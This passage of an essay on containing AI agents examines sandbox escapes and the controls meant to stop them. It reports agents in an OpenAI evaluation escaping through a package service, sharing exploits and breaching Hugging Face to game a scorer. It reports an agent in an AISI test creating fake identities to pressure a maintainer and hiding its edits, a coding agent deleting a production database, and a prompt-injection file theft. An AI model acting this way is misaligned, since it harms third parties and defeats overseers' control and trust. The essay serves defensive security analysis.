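One view is that mature isolation software holds and the weak parts are the ones companies write themselves. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), seccomp and gVisor have been dependable in its products, while its own proxy failed. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the course of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026.

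Those who disagree cite the same breach and argue that a capable agent will eventually find a gap in any system it shares with something valuable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee containment during testing, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

### What OpenAI's test environment was meant to prevent

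The breach began during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages. It controlled the network separately, mainly to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic and connections to prohibited destinations. The agents were also supposed to work alone.

The containers installed packages through Artifactory, a commercial package service from JFrog that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet so that the containers didn't have to. This arrangement is common and sensible, but it let every agent reach a shared service that had internet access. Many of the workloads also used the same Artifactory credential.

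Artifactory failed as a boundary in two ways. Agents could leave text in it for other agents to read, so it became a message board. It also had flaws that let agents use its internet access for their own requests, which made it what Hardy called a confused deputy.

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first got onto the internet through Artifactory in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory.

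On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers, so the containers had presumably failed. One of the agents then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting flaws in the company's own software and using login credentials they had found exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day.

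### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

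Most agents in the evaluation therefore never used the board. Containment can still fail, because one agent can find a way out and share it with others. OpenAI's agents repeatedly shared credentials and working techniques with agents that had not found them. The chance that one isolated agent escapes is a poor estimate of the risk when its discoveries remain available to other agents after its session ends.

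The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answer key, which is the common account repeated in TechRadar.

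Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read the enormous transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's security repairs, so the explanation of why the boundary failed comes from OpenAI.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing network access. It also cut the workloads off from Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. Removing the shared service was a more convincing fix than patching individual flaws, which had already failed once.

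OpenAI's longer-term design has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster of servers. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits. High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific jobs. OpenAI now treats supporting services as possible ways around the boundary, which the original design did not do well enough.

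OpenAI also changed its monitoring. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another model now reads the agents' reasoning during tool-using training and evaluation of its most capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Alerts also need somebody to act on them, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

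Gaps remained in September, when a model in training reached a public chatbot.

### How far the breach applies to ordinary deployments

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the agents without many of the protections its customers get, including the production cyber safeguards, the usual system prompts and automatic review. Some agents could reason for much longer than the company's products allow, and those agents were more likely to join the message board. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

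In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, run on records from the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. An office assistant with a solvable task and a normal reasoning limit also works under very different conditions. A company therefore can't use the breach to estimate how often its coding agent will attack another business.

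Nearly all the missing safeguards were in or around the model, though. A reviewer would not have removed the flaws in Artifactory, and many companies let sandboxed programs reach an internal package service. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part. It reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. An attacker with a similarly capable model can deliberately leave the safeguards off.

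The breach doesn't fit either side's account neatly. The component that failed, Artifactory, is a JFrog product that many companies use, not a home-made tool. But Wijk and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to isolate its users from one another. Software can be mature in its normal use but untested as a security boundary, so a component's age is a poor guide to its security unless it has spent those years resisting hostile programs.

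Coder's chief executive is right that the design had serious weaknesses, because a shared credential and a shared exit are hard to reconcile with least privilege. But "properly configured" is harder to define before an incident than after one. OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox, and the direct network block worked when an agent ran into it.

### Settings read before the user grants trust

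Flaws in commercial coding agents provide broader evidence than a single breach, although this evidence is limited to flaws that people have found and reported. Most of these flaws come from three design errors. In one, the harness acts on a project's settings before the user decides whether to trust the project.

A developer might download a stranger's repository just to review it. Claude Code prompts her to confirm that she trusts the folder, but it used to read the project's settings, which could include commands for it to run, at start-up before showing this prompt. Anthropic received three reports of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user had accepted the trust prompt before reading or running anything from the project.

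The sandbox was irrelevant here because the damage could happen before the agent had done anything. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a related flaw in Codex, which did not properly sanitize the settings in a malicious folder that the user opened. OpenAI has issued an update.

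### Enforcement inside the environment it polices

Anderson required that the checking mechanism be tamperproof. That is hard to achieve if part of the mechanism runs alongside the code it checks or gets its limits from that code.

According to ilsoftware.it, researchers at Accomplish found both errors in Codex in 2026. The desktop version kept trusted and untrusted code in the same memory, along with the secret used to distinguish authorised requests from unauthorised ones. The command-line version used a path in the agent's own request to determine where the agent could write. OpenAI fixed both within eight days of the report, in desktop build 26.818.21641 and command-line version 0.149.0.

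The second error had a precedent. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Openai/Codex package* records a 2025 flaw in which Codex could treat a folder name generated by the model as the limit of the writable area. The block on network access still worked, and OpenAI released a patch. A safe design sets the limit from the user's session, never from the model's output. The error came back in another tool, which suggests that the first fix didn't establish this rule across the product.

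Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) attributes another flaw, in Codex's JavaScript environment, to poor isolation of the sandboxed code. In all these cases, the operating system could be working correctly while the product set the wrong limits for it to enforce or gave the agent a way to request wider ones.

### Trusted software that uses the agent's files

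Codex makes `.git` read-only because programs outside the sandbox trust its contents. However, according to the security company Aikido, the Linux sandbox in Codex versions up to 0.80.0 could leave `.git` writable because it did not first mount the folder read-only. Aikido rated the risk low, and version 0.81.0 fixed the problem.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a more serious flaw of this kind, rated 8.5 out of 10 for severity. The sandboxed agent could write commands into a settings file, and Cursor later ran them outside the sandbox with the user's access (Vaughan, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*).

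The Codex application on Windows showed the same mismatch. OpenAI's sandbox confined the agent's commands, but the application's own Git functions ran with the developer's full privileges, according to Vaughan (2026). Until version 0.95.0, Codex also treated one Git command as safe because of its name, although some of that command's options could do more than read.

The general fix is to treat every file the agent can write as untrusted, even when the editor or the harness reads it. A product can make the dangerous files read-only, or run the program that uses them under the same restrictions as the agent. OpenAI's example of Prettier shows that both are harder than they sound.

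All of these product flaws are in the software around the isolation mechanisms. Exploiting them did not require breaking a hypervisor or gVisor, which supports Anthropic's view. But researchers may look more often at new products, where flaws are easier to find and companies pay for them. The record is weaker evidence of how long a kernel would withstand thousands of agents searching it for flaws at once.

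### Counting the routes past a gateway

If boundaries usually fail along a route nobody was watching, a company needs to know whether it has found all the routes. The obvious approach is to list them and test each one. Son (2026) did this in *Governed MCP* for Anima OS, an experimental operating system whose kernel includes the gateway that checks tool calls.

Son put the gateway outside the agent's process because many safety checks are libraries that run in the same process as the agent's code. Code with the same privileges can skip such a library or change its answer without exploiting any flaw. In Anima OS, agents run in a sandbox that cannot access the gateway's memory, and the gateway refuses all tool calls if the model it uses to judge them is unavailable.

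An earlier version of the paper claimed 123 paths, all of them mediated. Son withdrew that claim after building a new test that listed every path again. The test found 59, of which the gateway checks 43:

| Path from agent to system | Total | Checked | No check needed, in Son's judgement | Unchecked but able to reach a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions offered to sandboxed programs | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
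| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six open paths are system calls for tasks such as storing data and passing messages, and Son plans to close them in a later version. The corrected count is more useful than the old 100% because it shows where work remains. It also shows that a claim of complete mediation can easily be wrong, even when it comes from the system's sole author.

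The count covers direct calls that Son could enumerate. It excludes flaws in the kernel itself and assumes that the compiler isolating the agents' programs is correct. More fundamentally, a list of paths doesn't show everything each path allows. A list of OpenAI's network routes would have included package installation as a known path through an approved service, and an auditor could have marked it as mediated, even though the service could also carry messages and send requests anywhere.

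The gateway can also misjudge the requests that reach it. On Son's 101 sample requests, it let through 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Using only its fixed rules, without the model's judgement, it let through 27 of the 37 dangerous ones.

### Approval gates that don't stop the run

Mediation can also be incomplete when a harness pauses for approval while another part of the same run continues. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested for this problem in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

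Suppose a model requests two actions together: deleting a customer's records, which needs approval, and emailing the customer to confirm the deletion. The framework holds the deletion for the operator's approval but sends the email in the meantime, because the pause applies only to the deletion. If the operator says no, the customer will already have received an email saying that the records are gone.

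Khan found this leak in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, offers review only after the action. His tests used small fixed programs without a model, so the fault is in the frameworks' control flow. He then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions running in the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 363 that depended on the approval did.

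In LangGraph, an action completed before the pause could happen again when the run resumed. In every framework, Khan found a case where the caller learned that a run had been cancelled, but its action still took effect. The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, a sound choice that shows the problem is avoidable.

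With real models in control, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. Every time a model produced the dangerous combination of requests, the run leaked. The tasks Khan wrote probably made that combination more common than it is in everyday use, since models tended to make changes one at a time in more realistic customer-service tasks. However, an injected instruction could reliably produce the combination.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program outside the framework that must authorise each action at the moment it would take effect. SoundGate holds the action until the operator decides, drops it after a refusal, recognises repeated requests and blocks late actions from a cancelled run. It stopped every violation Khan had measured in the six frameworks and still released approved actions.

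All of this depends on actions going through SoundGate. Khan can force network traffic through it with kernel controls, but a malicious tool that uses shared files or local connections needs separate restrictions. SoundGate therefore fixes the timing of the check but leaves the old problem of preventing tools from bypassing it.

### What formal verification covers

Khan described SoundGate's decision-making core in *TLA+*, a language for specifying a system's possible states and the steps between them. A checking program then searched up to 75 million states for one that broke the rules. He used other tools to prove properties of the core and to test how the real code behaves when several things happen at once.

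This is much stronger than trying a few examples, because errors in approval and cancellation often depend on events happening in a rare order. But Khan's proof covers a model of the core, and the deployed program could differ from that model. He compared the two over 12 million operations and found no difference. He describes this as evidence that the code follows the model and doesn't claim to have proved it.

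The proof also assumes that every action reaches SoundGate. It can show that a refused request stays refused, but it can't reveal a forgotten database password or an unlisted socket. For containment, that assumption is often the part most in doubt. Even a formally verified firewall would have let traffic through to Artifactory if its rules allowed it.

### Scoring sandboxes from 0 to 4

A company choosing a sandbox rarely has either a proof or a full list of paths. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, tries to make products comparable. As TechRadar describes it, the taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, from isolation of the running code up to logging, and scores the strength of each one:

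| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation | Proxy settings that a program can ignore |
| 2 | Software the program can't bypass from inside, though an operator could reconfigure it | A proxy as the only approved exit |
| 3 | The kernel, with no way to undo the limit once applied | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | The absence of the resource from the sandbox | No network device, or a key kept outside |

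The distinction between scores of 1 and 3 is useful because buyers might otherwise find both kinds of control described as "network isolation". OpenAI's first Windows sandbox would presumably score 1 for its network block.

The project has scored 26 products, mostly from their documentation, and supplies a test program that can check a real sandbox. Coder's chief executive tried to score OpenAI's environment from public statements and mostly couldn't. He scored the network boundary at about 2 and pointed out that the taxonomy doesn't cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly a warning reaches a person, and that speed mattered a great deal in July.

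A score for each layer can also miss an exit that the layer deliberately allows. If OpenAI had used the kernel to restrict its containers to Artifactory, the network layer might have earned a 3, but the agents could still have left by the same route. Only a 4 would have removed that route, because the containers would have had no network access and would have received their packages some other way. Companies should therefore ask which services a sandboxed program can still reach, and what those services can reach in turn.

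### A test that could settle the dispute

The existing evidence doesn't clearly favor either view. OpenAI's agents had a shared service to attack, so the breach doesn't show what they would have done without one. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the security company's attacking test agents has escaped its sandbox. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a vendor describing its own design.

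A better test would use two environments with the same mature isolation, such as a microVM with network controls outside it. In the first, agents would have no network access or shared services. In the second, they would have a package service, a code repository and the other connections that companies normally provide. The experiment would run on equipment physically disconnected from the internet, with a decoy system outside each sandbox for escaping agents to find.

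The agents would need to be as capable and persistent as those in July, with large reasoning budgets, some impossible tasks and no production safeguards. An independent team would define beforehand what counts as an escape, publish the configuration and record which component failed. It would then repeat the runs with one control switched off at a time. If removing a single control lets agents reach the decoy, the layers weren't as independent as the designers thought.

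An escape from the first environment would be strong evidence against the claim that mature isolation holds. If agents escaped only from the second, the claim could still be true, but companies would have to stop treating connected services as harmless. An absence of escapes is harder to interpret. After *n* independent attempts with no success, the true escape rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so 3,000 failed attempts would put it below roughly 0.1%.

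That calculation fails if the agents can communicate. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were closer to one large attempt than to 1,200 small ones, so testers would have to run the entire group many times, which would be expensive. They would also need to repeat the test for stronger models and after significant changes to the environment. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously. Outside researchers could learn much more if the company published the failed attempts along with the successful ones.

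## Can the boundary tell a harmful action from a permitted one?

Suppose the agent in the staging task stays within every limit. It calls `delete_records` with the right table and server and a valid cut-off date of 1 October 2025, and the database deletes 41,200 rows. But the developer meant records more than two years old. The kernel handled a permitted connection and the gateway passed a valid call, but neither had any information about what she meant by "old".

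Steinder and Franke call this kind of problem a semantic gap. Policy engines work on structured fields such as a table name or a date, but a rule about what the user wanted has to handle ordinary language. They note that no formal policy language exists for this yet, so current products use models as classifiers, which brings back the uncertainty that fixed rules were meant to remove.

### Files that left through an approved address

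Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only approved addresses. One of them is `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported an attack that used this address to steal files.

The attack began with a file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key, so they arrived in the attacker's account. The egress proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist.

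Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as granting access to every function available at the listed address. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. When the company allowed its own API, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token the machine received for the current session. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put this check in the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Because the proxy runs there, an agent with full control of the machine might be able to tamper with it.

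A stronger sandbox or a separate kernel would not have stopped the original attack, because Claude had permission to read the files and contact the address. Credential injection would have stopped it if the proxy had replaced any key in the request, since the upload would then have gone to the user's own account. Rules that follow data could also have worked, but only if somebody had labelled the malicious file untrusted, and a file in the user's own folder could easily have been labelled trusted.

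The theft would also have been hard to find later. Anthropic points out that after an injected instruction succeeds, the log contains only a successful, authorised call, so it prefers to scan tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds a delay.

### Unsanctioned actions on the open internet

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents ran in virtual machines but had open internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

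Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is high, but its runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts, files and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and this traffic set off an alert at the institute. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They have found no evidence of real-world harm.

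AISI says some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. Other agents did the same with correct instructions. Nobody had told them not to contact real people. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them. Keeping credentials outside the virtual machines would not have prevented the attack on the project, because the agent created its own accounts. Data labels would have done little, since the agent wasn't leaking a secret or obeying a planted instruction. An allowlist of domains would have helped only if it left out GitHub, where the agents might reasonably have looked for tools. A proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub but blocked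 agents from creating accounts or proposing changes would have stopped the attack on the project.

A reviewer that compared each action with the task might also have objected to the fake identities. The institute plans to add monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, finer network controls, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. In July, the check that worked was a person who read the proposed code and decided it was malicious.

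### A production database deleted with a valid token

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company was using Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch (quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*).

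On the user's computer, the agent found an access token for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. It used the token to send Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the identifier of the storage volume that held the production data. Railway says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that the request was properly authenticated, so the API carried it out immediately, as it would have for an ordinary deployment script.

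Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental companies could not access bookings or customer records. Crane first believed the backups were gone too and three months of reservations were lost. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway recovered all the data. Crane confirmed the recovery the following Monday.

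When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent apologized and listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without the user's approval. A model's later account of itself is poor evidence of why it acted, but the apology suggests that the rule existed only as an instruction to the model and that nothing outside the model enforced it.

Several controls would have stopped this deletion. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, and a staging token could not have deleted the production volume. The agent instead found a token for the whole account. Abdelwahab blames this partly on a set-up process that didn't make the narrower choice obvious. Codex's default network block would also have stopped the request, as would a virtual machine without the token file or a kernel rule that cut off the network once a program had read that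 file.

Blocking instructions from outsiders would not have helped, because no outsider was involved. A gateway would have helped only if the agent had no other route to Railway. Railway already had safer routes, including a dashboard that delayed deletions, but the agent called the API directly. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server and claims that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse any predefined tool that has a harmful effect.

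### A model that judges system calls

One response to these cases is to give the boundary more information about the task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) does this for system calls. It makes the kernel pause a call while a language model, the arbiter, decides whether the call is reasonable for the job the user requested.

Their example is a malicious tool called `validate_patch`. It checks a code change, as advertised, but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a file that holds password information for groups of users. A reviewer that reads only tool calls has no reason to object, because the call and its output look normal. AgentBouncer pauses the deletion itself and handles it as follows:

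1. Seccomp holds the system call and passes it to a separate program, which treats it as a request to perform an operation on a particular file, program or process.
2. That program looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a fixed profile of 60 permitted kinds of access, such as running standard system programs. It also checks whether the arbiter has already approved the whole folder.
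3. If nothing matches, the arbiter receives the request, the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.
4. The arbiter refuses anything unsafe. If an action seems safe but its purpose is unclear, the arbiter needs to be more certain of its safety before allowing it.
5. A refused call fails with a permission error. The tool can often carry on, and the agent receives a note about the refusal.

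Whether an action should be permitted can depend on the task. If the user asks the agent to add a folder to `PATH`, the arbiter should let it edit `.bashrc`. If the user asked only for changes to a README, the arbiter should refuse that edit. A fixed file rule would have to either allow the edit in both tasks or block it in both.

AgentBouncer blocks direct outside connections and sends web requests through a proxy that decrypts them, so the arbiter can read each request's address, type and body.

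Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: a planted instruction, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. They ran the resulting 340 attacks while an agent worked on real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They also ran the agent without attacks to measure how much each defence interfered with normal work.

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed without an attack |
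|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, using fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, using a model | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events after they happen, using a model | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls before they happen, using a model | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | System calls, using only the fixed profile | 0% | 8.2% |

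Small differences in the last column could be due to chance, because there were only 85 tasks. The bottom row is the best evidence for adding a model. The fixed profile stopped every attack but also stopped the agent from saving its changes. The comparison with AgentSentinel shows why timing matters. AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion of `/etc/gshadow` and killed the process, but only after the file was gone.

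AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to an average task, which took 60 seconds without it. The arbiter made about 8 of the 28,000 decisions in each task; the profile and stored decisions handled the rest. If the arbiter had judged every call, a task would have taken more than 25 hours.

### The return of a fallible judge

AgentBouncer makes a language model, the arbiter, part of the sandbox's boundary, which was meant to be a limit that persuasive text couldn't change. An attacker can influence some of what the arbiter reads. Joos and Pradel withhold tool results from it, as Anthropic's auto mode does with its reviewer, but they include the agent's stated reason for a call. When the attacker could add text to the user's task, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.1% for the other two attack routes.

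All 36 successful attacks came from six of the 17 attack categories, where they made up 30% of the attempts. Most of the successful attacks were actions that could easily be innocent, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks that wrote malicious code into `.bashrc` succeeded 5 times out of 20, partly because the arbiter received information about which file the program was trying to write, but not the content. Stored approvals caused two more failures. In one, the arbiter had approved a whole system folder after a harmless request to read one file in it.

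More context would fix some of these errors, but only if it includes the relevant details. In the Cowork theft, AgentBouncer's arbiter would have received the address and the uploaded contents, but not the request's header, where an API key normally travels. The arbiter might still have refused the upload as unnecessary, but it couldn't have detected that the key belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's simple token check would have been more reliable.

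The arbiter would have been more likely to catch the PocketOS deletion. The request specified the operation, and a routine staging task did not call for deleting a volume. But the volume's identifier was a string of letters and numbers, which might not have shown that the volume belonged to production.

When AgentBouncer approves a call, any separate limits on the container still apply, unlike with Codex's Auto-review. This makes AgentBouncer reasonable as an extra layer, even if its error rate is too high for it to be the only layer.

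To show that the arbiter was enough by itself, its developers would need to test it against attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues did with other defences, and not only against a fixed set of 340 attacks. They would also need to test it on ordinary, vague requests and ask the people who made them which actions they wanted. The arbiter would have to make very few mistakes in both tests, even when an attacker tries thousands of times, without refusing so much legitimate work that users turn it off.

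### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

The other response is to try to make the effects of bad actions recoverable, since some will pass every check. It builds on Steinder and Franke's distinction between *reversible* actions, *compensable* actions (which a later action can make up for) and *irreversible* actions.

The class often depends on the system that receives the request. Deleting a Railway volume through the API was irreversible for the customer until April 2026, when Railway changed the API to keep deleted volumes for 48 hours. The class also depends on the request's arguments. An overpayment to an honest supplier is compensable because the supplier can return the money, but a payment to a thief probably isn't. A company therefore can't always assign one class to a whole tool.

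Compensation is difficult with agents. Engineers often build a long transaction as a *saga*, in which every step has a prepared action to compensate for it if a later step fails. For example, a booking system might cancel a car reservation when the customer's payment fails. Steinder and Franke point out that designers of sagas know the steps in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. It may combine them in a way that nobody has prepared a remedy for.

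### Staged writes, delayed deletion and separate backups

In a *staged write*, the agent's change goes into a temporary copy and takes effect only after a check. Steinder and Franke recommend *copy-on-write* storage for code that agents generate. The agent sees what looks like the normal files, but the system saves its changes separately and leaves the originals unchanged. Railway's dashboard similarly collects infrastructure changes and shows the user the differences before deployment.

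Staging could solve the misunderstanding over "old". The gateway could start a database transaction, run the deletion and report the number of rows and their dates before making the deletion permanent. If the developer noticed that the newest deleted record was from September 2025, she would know the agent had misunderstood her and could cancel the transaction. The report gives her better information than the original command did, but she still has to read it, and people who approve prompts automatically may approve a list of changes just as quickly.

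*Delayed deletion* removes an item from normal use but keeps the data for a fixed period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied its 48-hour delay on dashboard deletions to API deletions too, and delayed the deletion of backups. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time and the agent can't use its token to shorten the delay. It also covers only the operations the provider has chosen. For example, a delay on deleting a storage volume wouldn't preserve rows deleted with `psql` from a table inside that volume.

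Some mistakes take much longer than two days to discover. Steinder and Franke describe agent failures that begin with an outdated record at one step and become visible many steps later, and they warn that agents can conceal failures or delete the evidence. They recommend an audit log that the agent can't modify. Staff could then at least find out when the damage began and which backup came before it.

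Backups need the same protection. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports Crane's statement that a single call deleted the database and all its volume-level backups. A backup gives little protection against an agent that can delete it with the same token as the database. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any. The safest arrangement is a copy that none of the agent's credentials can change or delete. Restoring it still takes time, and the company may lose whatever it recorded after the last copy.

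### Actions that must happen only once

An agent can also do damage by repeating a correct action. Zhang's runtime does not automatically resend a payment after a crash, but an agent faces the same problem whenever the bank's reply is lost and it receives only a timeout error. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it may pay twice if it retries or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

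Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, argues that a more capable model can't reliably solve this problem. Let *s*(paid) and *s*(unpaid) be the two possible situations and *O* be what the agent can observe. After the timeout,

*O*(*s*(paid)) = *O*(*s*(unpaid))

The agent has the same information in both cases but needs to act differently in each, so it can only guess. The service can fix this by letting the agent check the payment's status or by making a repeated request harmless.

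A unique identifier lets the bank recognize a repeated payment request. The harness or gateway attaches the identifier to the payment, and the bank stores it with the result. If the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the stored result without making another payment. The component that retries must reuse the original identifier, because a new one would look like a new payment. The staging deletion needs less protection because, with a fixed cut-off date, the rows deleted in the first run are no longer there to delete in the second.

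A *guarded write* protects a record from changes based on out-of-date information. The agent's request includes the version of the record it read, and the service refuses the change if someone has updated the record since. For example, this would prevent an agent from overwriting a customer's new address with an old one.

Wang tested these features with three models, keeping the task and the failure the same. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, better handling of repeated requests reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. When records were outdated or permissions had changed, stronger checks reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 points. Each comparison used 72 matched pairs. Wang designed the tasks to trigger these failures, mostly in simulated systems, so the results show that the features work but don't measure how often companies need them.

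### Testing whether recovery is enough

Recovery would have helped most with PocketOS, where the missing data still existed. It wouldn't have helped with the stolen Cowork files, because even if Anthropic could find and delete the attacker's copy, that wouldn't show that nobody had read it. In AISI's tests, the institute and GitHub removed material the agents had left behind, but they couldn't undo the attempt to deceive the maintainer.

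A company could test its ability to recover by building a full copy of its production systems and giving a hostile agent the same access as the real agent. The hostile agent would delete, alter and duplicate as much as it could. In some trials, staff would start repairs immediately, and in others they would wait until the deletion delay had passed. They would then measure how long recovery took, how much data was missing and which effects they couldn't undo.

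Recovery would be enough for that agent if staff could restore everything important within a time the company could tolerate, even if they discovered the damage late. If only a few rare kinds of action were irreversible, the company could require a person's approval for those and let the rest run. Recovery would not be enough for an agent that can read customer data and contact outside services, however good the backups were, unless another control limited what it could send.

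## Who writes the rules, and what does mediation cost?

In the staging task, a gateway rule that blocks deletions of more than 50,000 rows allows today's cleanup but will block the same cleanup once the table has grown by a quarter. Somebody then has to raise the limit, and the easiest choice is to set it so high that it never blocks anything.

Advocates of tight limits say they save work because nobody has to watch an agent that can do little damage, and Anthropic's sandbox did sharply reduce permission prompts. Critics reply that tight limits either break useful tasks or annoy people into loosening the limits, and many Claude Code users have adopted very broad rules. Which side is right depends largely on how well the rules fit the task, and therefore on who writes them.

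### Five possible authors

Vendors write default rules without knowing the projects they will apply to, and they get complaints when a default breaks a build, so their defaults tend to leave gaps. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, hooks, start-up commands for local MCP servers and scripts bundled with an agent's skills often run outside the sandbox.

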